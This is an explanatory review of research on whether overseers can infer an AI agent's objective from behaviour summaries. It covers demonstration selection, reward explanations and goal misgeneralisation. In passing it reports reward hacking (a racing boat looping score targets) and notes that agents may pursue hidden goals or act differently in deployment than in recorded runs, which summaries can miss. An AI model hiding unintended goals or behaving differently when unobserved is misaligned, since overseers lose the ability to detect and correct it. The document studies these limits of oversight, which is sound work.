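# Can people tell an AI agent's objective from a summary of its behaviour?

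## Behaviour summaries and what an overseer reads from them

A behaviour summary is a small selection of recordings of an AI agent at work, or a written account of its behaviour, meant to teach a person how the agent acts in general. Overseers rely on summaries because they don't have time to watch everything an agent does, and can't watch what it would do in situations that have not come up yet. For example, an engineer who has to approve a delivery robot watches a few runs and judges from them how it will act in others. Since the late 2010s, researchers in robotics and explainable AI have tested how well people make such judgements, and in particular whether they can tell what the agent's objective is.

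Suppose a self-driving car has to move from the middle lane of a highway into the right lane, where there is already another car. It can speed up and cut in ahead, or brake and merge behind. A person watching learns something from either choice about how the car trades speed against safety. If the right lane is empty, the person doesn't learn this, because a cautious car and an aggressive one would change lanes in much the same way. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts from this contrast. Its simplest case is a car alone on the highway, which stays in its lane at the speed limit whatever its priorities.

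A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The objective is what the behaviour aims at. Researchers usually write the objective as a reward function, a formula that scores situations and actions, and the agent acts so as to collect the highest total score over time. In the driving study the reward was a weighted sum of five features:

reward = w₁ × closeness to the other car + w₂ × acceleration + w₃ × departure from the starting speed + w₄ × turning + w₅ × distance from the goal

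All five weights were negative, so every feature lowered the reward. Closeness had a weight of −64, and the other four had weights between −0.1 and −1. Huang and colleagues describe the car as not overly cautious about other traffic, despite the large weight on closeness. The closeness feature runs on a different scale from the rest, so the raw weights are a poor guide to how the car drives. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a user study set in a grid where an agent collects coloured balls and avoids lava, uses the same kind of weighted sum and trains six different policies, each with its own set of weights.

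A demonstration is a recorded run of consecutive situations, together with the action the agent took in each. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) defines a summary as *k* demonstrations, each *l* steps long, and treats *k* as a budget on the viewer's time and attention. According to Huang and colleagues, the viewer needs only a qualitative sense of the trade-offs the agent makes and does not have to recover the weights.

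### Choosing what to show

Unedited footage makes a poor summary, since a self-driving car may spend an hour of it stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir's algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for moments when the choice of action matters a great deal, and it takes the agent's own estimates as the guide. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with reward as the feedback) carry an estimate of the value of each action, written Q(s, a): the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and its worst action:

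importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A highway exit scores high because missing it means a long delay, while a choice between two city streets scores low if both give the same arrival time.

The algorithm runs the agent through simulated games, 50 of them in the Pac-Man experiments, and computes this score at every step. A situation enters the summary if there is still room or if it outscores the least important situation already there, which it then replaces. Each of the summary's five clips covers 40 steps around a chosen moment, ten of them after it, and the algorithm leaves a gap of 50 steps before it considers another moment. High-scoring moments often look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one. This lets a lower-scoring clip stay in the summary if it shows a different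 kind of situation.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea with a different formula. It calls a state, or situation, critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than some threshold. Where no action values are available, a state is critical if the policy almost always picks from the same few actions. Subtracting the average can give a much smaller result than subtracting the worst value. If a state has nine harmless actions worth 0 and one disastrous action worth −100, the best value exceeds the worst by 100 but the average by only 10. Amir and Amir, who subtract the worst value, concede that their measure may make little sense where an agent has many actions and would never consider the worst. In the 2018 driving study, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps, took the most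 critical tenth, sorted those states into ten clusters of similar scenes and showed the most critical scene from each. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises what such definitions have in common as a state that significantly affects the agent's behaviour.

Both formulas use the agent's action values, so errors in those values affect the summary. Amir and Amir warn that a badly trained agent, whose action values are inaccurate, may fail to recognise the situations a person would think important. If stopping at red lights makes no difference to a car's value estimates, a summary built on those estimates may contain no red lights.

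An importance score also takes no account of what the viewer already believes or how the viewer reasons. Machine teaching accounts for both. It is the reverse of machine learning, in that the learner and its learning method are fixed and the teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings the learner close enough to the right answer. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) poses this problem for a student who tries to infer the reward function behind expert demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2018) solve a version of it in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their smallest example is a grid of six cells, one of them grey, with an exit in the upper left corner. One demonstration avoids the grey cell on a route where doing so requires no detour. The learner can conclude that grey is no better than white, but the two might be equally bad. A demonstration that starts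 in the top right corner has to detour around the grey cell, and that single run narrows down the reward as far as the complete policy would.

When the learners are people, the teacher also has to guess what they expect. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. A viewer can tell that the robot is penalised for crossing mud, but not how heavily. In the next scene, a detour would take four extra steps. A viewer who has learnt only that mud is bad may expect another detour, but the robot drives through the mud because the penalty for mud is only three times the penalty for a step. From this surprise, the viewer can infer that crossing the mud is no worse for the robot than taking four extra steps.

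A scene's importance score can differ from how much the scene teaches the viewer. Going through the mud and going around it differ by about one step's worth of reward in both scenes, so selecting scenes by importance might well leave them out. An emergency stop for a pedestrian would score very high, but the viewer would learn little from it about how the car balances speed against comfort, since almost any sensible set of weights produces the same stop.

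How well machine teaching works depends on how accurately it models the viewer. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible models. A viewer may use something like inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), inferring a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal and then predicting what an agent with that reward would do elsewhere. Or the viewer may do something closer to imitation learning, predicting each action from similar cases already seen, without forming any belief about the agent's objective. After watching the car cut in, a viewer using IRL concludes that its reward function favours speed and expects it to overtake a slow truck as well. An imitating viewer expects the car to cut in again the next time there is a car alongside, but has no particular basis for predicting what it will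 do behind a truck. Psychologists have evidence that people reason in both ways, and researchers have turned each into a formal model of human inference.

### What counts as understanding the agent

Studies in this field give viewers quite different tasks but tend to report the results of all of them as understanding. Most of the tasks fall into four types.

One way to test a summary is to ask people to predict the agent's next action. Lage and colleagues had people study a summary and then say what the agent would do in situations the summary left out. Huang and colleagues' 2017 driving study tested longer-range predictions. People saw four possible manoeuvres in a new traffic scene and picked the one that best matched the car's style.

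Another task is naming the agent's objective. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward function: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. Viewers saw an explanation of one agent's decision and chose that agent's goal from the list.

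Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They asked participants to choose the better of two agents to play on their behalf, with a bonus of ten cents per correct choice. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped participants choose. The fourth task is noticing a fault, which Huang and colleagues tested in 2018 by planting errors in summaries of a Pong player.

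A person can correctly predict an agent's next action and still be wrong about its goal, because reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward over a whole episode and a single step can serve many goals. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) gives the example of a game in which a soldier steps north to protect a villager from a skeleton. A viewer could predict that step while believing that the soldier only wants to kill skeletons. When Towers and colleagues told participants the agent's next action, participants identified its goal 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so an overseer who checked them one by one might still miss the larger plan.

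Inferring an agent's behaviour from its objective is also unreliable. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who has the reward function must still work out which behaviour earns the most reward, and that this is hard when there are many features or vague ones, such as "aggressiveness" in driving.

People can choose the better of several agents without knowing what the agents' objectives are. Amir and Amir's three agents differed only in how long they had trained, so participants could rank them by skill without considering their objectives. A ranking also doesn't show whether the better agent is good enough. In the 2018 driving study, the better policy still crashed once every 700 time steps, compared with once every 640 for the worse one, though many of those crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake.

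Seeing how a model works can help people predict its output but make them worse at correcting its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see the workings of a model with just two inputs were the best at predicting its output. But when the model badly overpriced an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the workings corrected it less than people who couldn't. The difference nearly vanished once the experimenters flagged such apartments as unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. A pricing model has no policy or objective, so the study only suggests that overseers of agents might make the same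 mistake.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared explanations from a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals. People who predicted the AI's answer put more trust in explanations that showed similar meals. People who made the judgement themselves, with the AI's advice, put more trust in explanations that listed ingredients, but they recognised the AI's errors better when shown similar meals. A summary that does well in a prediction test, or that viewers say they like, may therefore be the wrong one for an overseer.

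An overseer's main task is to notice faults. In Huang and colleagues' 2018 paper, the overseer decides whether to deploy the agent and, once it is running, when to take control from it. A fault that appears in a clip is easy to notice if the overseer knows the task. In the paper's Pong experiment, which had 72 participants across six conditions, seeing a wrong move sharply lowered people's trust. When the summary instead lacked a situation that the agent should have treated as critical, trust ratings did not fall significantly, and the tendency to take control more often was weak enough to be due to chance. To notice such a gap, a viewer has to infer from the states shown which other states the agent treats as critical. The researchers suspect that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is a simple game.

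The overseer has to extrapolate to anticipate faults that the clips don't show. A safety driver may only need to predict what the car will do next, as long as the road resembles what the summary showed. Identifying the objective matters more when the situation is new or when the objective itself is the fault. One of Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents earns reward for eating dots and another earns it only for staying alive, so both have good reason to dodge ghosts. A clip of either agent dodging a ghost would look like competent play, and an overseer who wanted the dots eaten would have no reason to object.

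## Four views on whether people can infer objectives from summaries

An overseer who has seen Ms. Pac-Man only dodge ghosts needs better evidence about her objective. A clip in which she passes up a dot that she could safely have eaten would help show whether she aims to survive or to eat dots. The overseer could also read the reward function, or look into how the developers trained the agent. Some researchers reply that nobody can choose good clips without knowing more about how viewers reason. Most authors hold a qualified version of one of these four views, and some have written in support of two or three.

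### Well-chosen demonstrations can teach an objective

The case comes from Huang and colleagues, in their 2017 driving study, and from Lee and colleagues. In outline:

1. An agent's behaviour follows from its objective, so a person who grasps the objective can anticipate the agent in new situations.
2. People already read goals from actions, by reasoning that resembles IRL.
3. Some situations reveal much more about the objective than others, and a program can work out which.
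4. So a small set of well-chosen demonstrations can teach people the objective, and faster than chance encounters with the agent would.

The first premise explains why these researchers teach the objective rather than a list of typical moves. *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations*, a research statement by Lee, gives an example of what can go wrong when nobody anticipates the behaviour that a reward function will produce. A racing boat learned to maximise its game score by looping over the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race quickly.

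Both groups also accept a second premise, from cognitive psychology, that people do this kind of inference imperfectly. Huang and colleagues point out that a viewer can't always tell the best route from one that is very slightly worse. Lee and colleagues doubt that viewers consider every alternative at each step of a robot's path, as the standard algorithm does. Viewers instead compare what they see with one or two things they had expected. Researchers who hold this view therefore want a program that chooses demonstrations for a viewer who infers only approximately. Lee adds that the most informative demonstration may be too hard to follow, and would pitch each one slightly beyond what the viewer already understands. Lee's thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), adds short tests between groups of demonstrations so that the program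 can update its estimate of what the viewer believes.

Huang and colleagues also assume that the viewer knows which features matter to the car, and Lee and colleagues told participants the features, leaving them only the weights to infer. Their argument therefore applies to people who already know what might matter to the agent and have to learn how much each thing matters. An overseer looking for an objective that nobody intended has no such list of features. The work is also small in scale. In a research statement, Lee describes reward functions with three features, in grid worlds where a program can go through every possible demonstration, and cites evidence that people struggle to reason about statistical relations among more than three variables.

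### Nobody yet knows enough about how people extrapolate

A program that selects demonstrations relies on a model of the viewer, and Lage and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when that model is wrong. Summaries built for a learner that infers rewards usually worked badly for one that imitates, and vice versa. In their study of people, most participants who studied a simulated HIV treatment matched new cases to old ones, while those who studied a grid world tended to reason about goals, though many described their reasoning too vaguely to classify. Lage and colleagues conclude that researchers should find out when people use each kind of reasoning, and should involve viewers in making summaries instead of relying on a fixed model of them.

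Viewers may attend to the wrong things, whether or not they think about goals. Some grid-world participants thought that the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although the instructions had told them that it navigated only by the colour of the tiles. A program that picks demonstrations based on colour would correct this belief only by chance. Lage and colleagues also suspect that people fall back on matching cases when a field is unfamiliar. If they are right, people who oversee agents outside their own expertise would be among the least likely to think about objectives.

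Huang and colleagues similarly caution at the end of their paper that a model based on IRL alone is "not sufficient for capturing how people extrapolate from observed robot behavior". Viewers who had seen the car make only one of two possible manoeuvres in a type of situation tended to expect that manoeuvre every time. The paper offers three other explanations: people may learn the policy directly, infer an objective from a richer set of features than the researchers had in mind, or reason in two stages, first guessing the broad manoeuvre and then filling in the details.

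Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, finds the question still open because no single teaching method has proved effective across domains, levels of difficulty and learners. Narayan had people correct mistaken demonstrations, and the findings suggest that making these corrections and explaining predictions aloud help people remember the robot's policy.

Lage and colleagues argue that a summary's designers can't infer from a good result with a simulated viewer that the summary will work with a real one. They still built a new selection method in the same paper that raised these doubts, and none of the authors discussed here wants to halt the design of summaries until psychologists have finished their work.

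### The viewer should be told the objective

If the developers have the reward function in a file, there seems little reason to make an overseer reconstruct it from video, since each step takes effort and can go wrong. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, write that showing people all the features and their weights may be the most direct and complete way to convey a reward function. They are considering a robot that is still learning what its user wants. If the robot has wrongly inferred that the user cares most about speed, she can correct it efficiently only if she knows what it has inferred, which the weights would show her.

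Sanneman and Shah also list three drawbacks of describing the reward. A person may be unable to keep many features in mind at once. The features may mean nothing to a human, as can happen in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from raw input. And a person who understands every weight may still be unable to work out what the agent will do, which is the objection Lee and colleagues raise. Sanneman and Shah therefore predicted that descriptions of the reward would work better in simple domains and demonstrations in complex ones.

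Their later experiments went against the prediction, at least for the number of features. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), direct information about the reward worked well however many features there were. The next best approach was abstraction, which merges several features into a broader concept that people can grasp more easily. Full information increased mental workload, and Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, treats the trade-off between completeness and workload as general. The evidence therefore favours telling people the objective, though not necessarily all of it.

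Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Actions to Words* that demonstration clips show fragments of behaviour and leave the viewer to piece together the agent's intent. Their system, SySLLM, uses a large language model to write a short account of the agent's goals and habits. (Sahar Admoni, the first author, is not the Henny Admoni who works with Lee.)

This differs from showing people the reward function, which developers already know. SySLLM gives a language model recordings of the agent converted into text, a description of the task, and the rewards received. The language model makes the inference for the viewer, and it can get it wrong. Admoni and colleagues themselves warn that careless use of language models could produce fluent, plausible descriptions that don't match the policy. An overseer who reads such an account has less work to do but also sees less of the evidence.

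Even a disclosed reward function is limited evidence of an agent's objective. It shows what the developers trained the agent to do, but the overseer may want to know whether the training worked.

### Behaviour is too weak as evidence of an objective

The most sceptical view questions behaviour itself as evidence, whoever interprets it. Its argument runs as follows:

1. In any limited set of situations, many different objectives would lead to the same behaviour.
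2. Better-chosen situations rule out some of these objectives, but a designer can choose situations only to separate the objectives that the designer has thought of.
3. Overseers most need to find the objectives that nobody thought of.
4. So they need evidence of other kinds, such as the data used in training or the internal workings of the model.

Researchers who favour summaries accept the first premise. Huang and colleagues write that in many environments parts of a robot's objective remain undetermined. Lage and colleagues note that many reward functions may fit the same recordings, so their algorithm needs a general principle for selecting one. A human viewer presumably selects whichever seems natural. The second premise is consistent with how the teaching programs work, since they start from a fixed list of features. But neither group draws the sceptical conclusion. Huang and colleagues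 treat undetermined objectives as a reason to choose demonstrations more carefully.

The conclusion is closer to the practice of people who audit language models for hidden objectives, since they may examine a model's training data and internals as well as its answers. They have more reason for concern when an agent might behave differently in use than in the recorded runs. An overseer could then reason soundly from accurate clips and still reach the wrong conclusion.

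One reply is that people may not need to distinguish objectives that lead to the same behaviour everywhere the agent will work, so the argument is strongest where agents will meet situations unlike the recorded ones. The other is that training data and internals also need interpretation. Finding that the training data rewarded flattery doesn't prove that the model now pursues it, and an investigator would want to check the suspicion against the model's behaviour. The overseer will probably read the investigator's report, which is also a summary.

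### Where the views are compatible

Huang and colleagues show that the views are largely compatible. They teach by demonstration, question their own model of the viewer, and suggest that future work add pictures of the objective or explanations in words.

Showing people an agent's behaviour and telling them its reward function are the easiest approaches to combine. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan which suggests that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numerical reward function. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) names both methods in its title. Sanneman's thesis gives a reason why both may be necessary. Her analysis of several tests of understanding found two separate components: how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches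 the agent's, and how closely the behaviour the person would choose matches the agent's policy. A list of weights directly helps with the first, and a demonstration with the second.

Teaching methods can also take doubts about human reasoning into account. A program that tests viewers between demonstrations, as Lee proposes, relies less on its initial assumptions about them, though it still has to interpret their answers. Other evidence could make demonstrations more useful. If examining the training data suggested two or three unintended objectives, someone could pick situations in which those objectives lead to different behaviour. The viewer would then have the list of possible objectives that the teaching experiments assume.

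The main conflict is over what information is enough. The view that good demonstrations are enough for an overseer to approve an agent contradicts the view that behaviour is never enough. Anyone who thinks a stated objective makes demonstrations unnecessary disagrees with Lee and colleagues.

### Five questions that divide them

1. How far does behaviour fix an objective? This comes before any question about people, since a perfect reasoner can't extract information that the demonstrations don't contain. Teaching by demonstration needs the objectives that remain possible to be few, or to lead to much the same behaviour wherever the agent will work. The sceptical view predicts that they will often be neither.

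2. How do people make the inference? If they reason back to a goal, a summary should contain the choices that reveal trade-offs. If they match new cases to old ones, it should cover as many kinds of case as possible.

3. Does better selection close the gap between what viewers conclude and what the evidence would allow them to conclude? Advocates of teaching expect it to, once the program models its viewers well enough. The results so far are mixed. When Lee and colleagues chose demonstrations to contradict what a viewer would expect, people did better on hard tests and worse on easy ones, with no significant difference overall.

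4. How accurate is accurate enough, and do people know when they are wrong? The standard depends on the decision: a passenger who wants to avoid being startled can tolerate more mistakes than an engineer who certifies the car. A mistaken overseer who feels unsure can ask for more evidence, while a confident one may approve the agent. Huang and colleagues built this into their scoring, which penalised wrong answers more heavily the more confident the person was. Lee and colleagues found that people's confidence fell as the tests got harder. That is encouraging, but a person can feel less sure about hard cases in general and still not know which answers are wrong.

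5. Can words replace demonstrations? They can do so only if whoever supplies them has the objective right and the reader can work out what it implies for the agent's behaviour. In the user study by Admoni and colleagues, 75.5% of participants preferred the written summaries to clips, and readers of the written summaries were at least as good at identifying the policy. Identifying a policy is an easier task than detecting an unintended objective, and a preference measures neither.

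## What behaviour leaves undecided about an objective

To see how far behaviour determines an objective, suppose that the viewer reasons perfectly. She knows which features the agent's reward function includes and how the world responds to each action, and she correctly assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. The only thing she doesn't know is how much weight the reward function gives each feature.

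Each demonstration lets her strike out the weights under which the agent should have done something else. What remains is the behaviour equivalence class, which Brown and Niekum define as the set of reward functions under which the behaviour is optimal. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the class consists of all the weights that satisfy inequalities of this form:

w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

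Here *s* is a situation in the recording, *a* is the action the agent took, and *b* is another action it could have taken. The list *w* holds the weights, one for each feature. μ(s,a) is a list of the same length that holds the amount of each feature the agent can expect to accumulate if it takes action *a* and then follows its usual policy. (Later amounts count for slightly less than earlier ones, which the examples below ignore.) μ(s,b) is the corresponding list if the agent starts with *b* instead. Subtracting the second list from the first, multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results gives the difference in total reward between the two choices. The inequality therefore requires the agent's choice to earn at least as much reward as the alternative.

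Each alternative to a recorded action adds an inequality, which can rule out weights that the other inequalities allow. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the set of objectives consistent with a complete policy, which covers every situation. A summary covers only some situations, so it can narrow the weights at most as far as the complete policy would.

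### How much a robot minds mud

The delivery robot from Lee and colleagues took a detour of two extra steps to avoid mud but did not take a detour of four. Suppose each detour would avoid a single patch of mud, and crossing a patch is as bad for the robot as taking three extra steps. The viewer doesn't know this number of steps and calls it *c*.

The two-step detour has one patch fewer and two steps more than driving through, so the difference between the two lists is (−1, +2). The weights are −c for a patch and −1 for a step. Because the robot chooses this detour, the weighted sum of the differences must be at least zero. This gives c − 2 ≥ 0, so a patch is at least as bad as two steps. When the robot drives through instead of taking the four-step detour, the difference is (+1, −4), which gives 4 − c ≥ 0. c is therefore between 2 and 4.

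More scenes with one patch won't narrow the range, because any detour between the same two points on a grid adds an even number of steps, so there is no three-step detour to test. But suppose the direct path crosses three patches. The robot takes a detour that adds eight steps, since the mud's total penalty would be nine, and refuses one that adds ten. So 3c is at least 8 and at most 10, and the penalty per patch, c, lies between 2.67 and 3.33. Five patches, with detours that add 14 and 16 steps, would narrow it to between 2.8 and 3.2.

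A scene with two patches and a six-step detour could determine c exactly, because both routes are equally good for the robot and it might take either. If the viewer sees it take both, and knows that neither was a mistake, the two inequalities can both hold only if c is 3. A viewer who wasn't sure that the robot always chose well might just think it was inconsistent.

The viewer learns only the ratio of the weights, because weights of −6 and −2 would send the robot along the same routes as −3 and −1. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the weights. This loses nothing an overseer cares about, since the ratio alone determines how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid mud.

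### Reward functions that no behaviour can separate

Many reward functions make the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every policy optimal.

Other reward functions in the set look more sensible. Suppose the developers give the robot a small bonus whenever it moves closer to its destination and deduct the same amount whenever it moves away. The bonuses and deductions add up to the same total on any route between the same two points, so the robot's choice of route doesn't change. Someone who read the two reward functions might well think they belonged to different robots. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes of this kind that each type of evidence fails to reveal, even with unlimited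 data.

Recordings of an agent's behaviour reveal little about the rewards in places it never goes. If a robot never enters the northern half of a town, a viewer can infer that nothing there is worth the trip, but not what the robot would do if someone set it down there. The rewards in the north could have almost any values that don't make the trip worthwhile.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective than a perfect one. A perfect robot's routes show which of two options it prefers, but not by how much. If a robot sometimes takes the worse route, and does so less often the worse that route is, the frequency of its mistakes shows the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy leaves fewer reward functions possible than a perfect agent's does. However, the viewer has to know the pattern of the mistakes, which is difficult with an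 unfamiliar machine.

### Strange goals or bad planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred about an agent that may be irrational in unknown ways. They split the agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions, well or badly. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The delivery robot may dislike mud and plan well, or it may love mud and always choose the worst route by its own standards. It would take the same routes in every possible scene either way, so watching it in more places can't show which explanation is right.

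Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what an agent's objective is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the explanation that the robot loves mud is about as simple as the explanation that it hates mud. Other absurd explanations are among the simplest of all, such as that the agent has no preferences and a fixed response to every situation, or that it earns a point for each action it happens to take. The explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to spell out the agent's particular biases. This last claim is a conjecture, and the formal results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

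Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that try to work out what people want. When a person watches a machine instead, the extreme cases are less worrying. The developers trained the robot to increase its reward, so people can set aside the idea that it works against that reward. Milder cases are harder to dismiss. A self-driving car that passes too close to cyclists may give their safety too little weight, or it may misjudge distances. These faults need different repairs, but they could look identical in the clips.

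People do often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. The same assumptions may be wrong for an AI agent, which can lead to serious errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that if the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward function is almost always wrong too. The same paper cites Hong and colleagues, who studied agents with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel, and found that even a tiny error in the assumed link can produce an enormous error in the inferred weights. These results show what can happen when algorithms infer rewards, but they don't measure how often people go wrong.

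### Right in training, wrong elsewhere

In the mud example, the viewer had the right list of features. Without that list, she can make a precise estimate about the wrong feature. If the robot was avoiding shade, and every patch of mud in the clips lay in the shade, she would arrive at the same numbers and attribute them to mud.

Trained agents do pick up the wrong feature in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues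 a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

A summary made from the training levels would show the agent dodging monsters and collecting coins. No viewer could tell from it whether the agent was after the coin or just heading right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and gives another example, in which developers train an agent on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to give the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. The two policies produce different labels only later, when the agent has to judge adversarial code.

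A success rate can also mislead a viewer about an agent's objective. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the small advantage might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, which would mean it picked up coins that happened to be in its way. A viewer who saw only the 59.13% could conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin and was mediocre at getting it.

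Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't seeking the coin, but doesn't show what it is seeking. It might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. As the sceptics would point out, they could design that test because they already suspected that the agent might be seeking the wall.

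It is hard to guess which feature an agent will have learned. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and tested each on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. In this much larger experiment, shape usually mattered more than colour. A viewer who generalised from one of these studies would often be wrong in the other.

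Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object of a new pair the agent would choose more often. So an agent can have consistent preferences that nobody intended and that its training task never reveals. Agents trained first on one object and then on another also kept some of their preference for the features of the first. Clips from the second stage of training couldn't have revealed this, because they contained only the second object. But Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of its training tasks. This supports the auditors of language models who look beyond behaviour, although agents in an eight-by-eight maze are very different from language models.

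More varied training makes these failures less common. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did much better when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to find it anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if levels where the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour are rare enough, an agent that always pursues the substitute scores almost as well as one that pursues the intended goal, so training does little to correct it. They propose training with an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible. In their example, a mouse has learned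 to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, and the adversary keeps moving the cheese until the mouse follows it. In theory, this prevents the failure if training is idealised, but in their grid worlds it only made the failure less common.

This partly answers the sceptics, because the adversary can find a revealing level even if no one has guessed the substitute goal. A designer could perhaps choose clips the same way. But the method needs a simulator that can produce unusual levels and a reliable score for the intended goal in them.

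### What a small sample misses

A viewer can also miss a fault that shows only in rare situations. Suppose a fault shows in 1% of situations and a summary contains 24 randomly chosen situations, the number Lage and colleagues showed people in their grid world. The chance that none of the 24 shows the fault is 0.99^24, or about 79%. The viewer would need 299 situations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault shows in only one situation in a thousand, the chance of missing it in 24 situations is about 98%, and the viewer would need nearly 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

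The calculation assumes that each situation is drawn independently, which makes most summaries seem more informative than they are, because consecutive moments in a clip tend to look alike. If the 24 situations came as six runs of four, and each run showed only one kind of situation, the chance of missing the 1% fault would rise to 94%.

Selecting clips by the agent's own value estimates can improve on these odds, but Amir and Amir's warning about inaccurate estimates applies to CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimates on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An importance score based on such estimates would probably not pick out the moment an overseer most needs to see, when the agent runs past a coin.

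The estimates didn't even match the agent's own behaviour. They were highest just before the end wall, yet the agent ran through it. Some agents also can't distinguish situations that differ in an important way, which Lage and colleagues call "blind spots". If a car's software can't distinguish an ambulance from a white van, scenes with either get the same importance score, so the score wouldn't favour the clip in which the car fails to give way to the ambulance.

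### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues support the reply that an overseer needn't distinguish between objectives that produce the same behaviour, and Brown and Niekum give a formal version of it. Someone who plans with any non-constant reward function in the complete policy's class earns as much of the agent's true reward as the agent does.

The viewer knows that the mud robot treats a patch as equal to between 2.67 and 3.33 steps. In a town where no two routes differ by more than four patches, any value in that range gives her routes that are as good for the robot as its own, so she doesn't need the exact one. But the exact value matters when the robot moves to a muddier town and meets five patches that it can avoid by taking 14 extra steps. If she assumed 2.7, she would expect it to drive through, but its true value is 3, so it takes the detour.

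Predictions based on a robot's past behaviour can fail more badly when the way the world works changes than when the map changes. Suppose that crossing a puddle soaks the parcel half the time. One robot loses three points for every crossing, whether or not the parcel gets wet. Another loses six points if the parcel gets wet and nothing if it stays dry. Both lose an average of three points per crossing, so both drive through the puddle rather than take four extra steps. Recordings of their routes from before the rainy season would not show which robot is which. In the rainy season, every crossing soaks the parcel, so the second robot takes the detour while the first still drives through.

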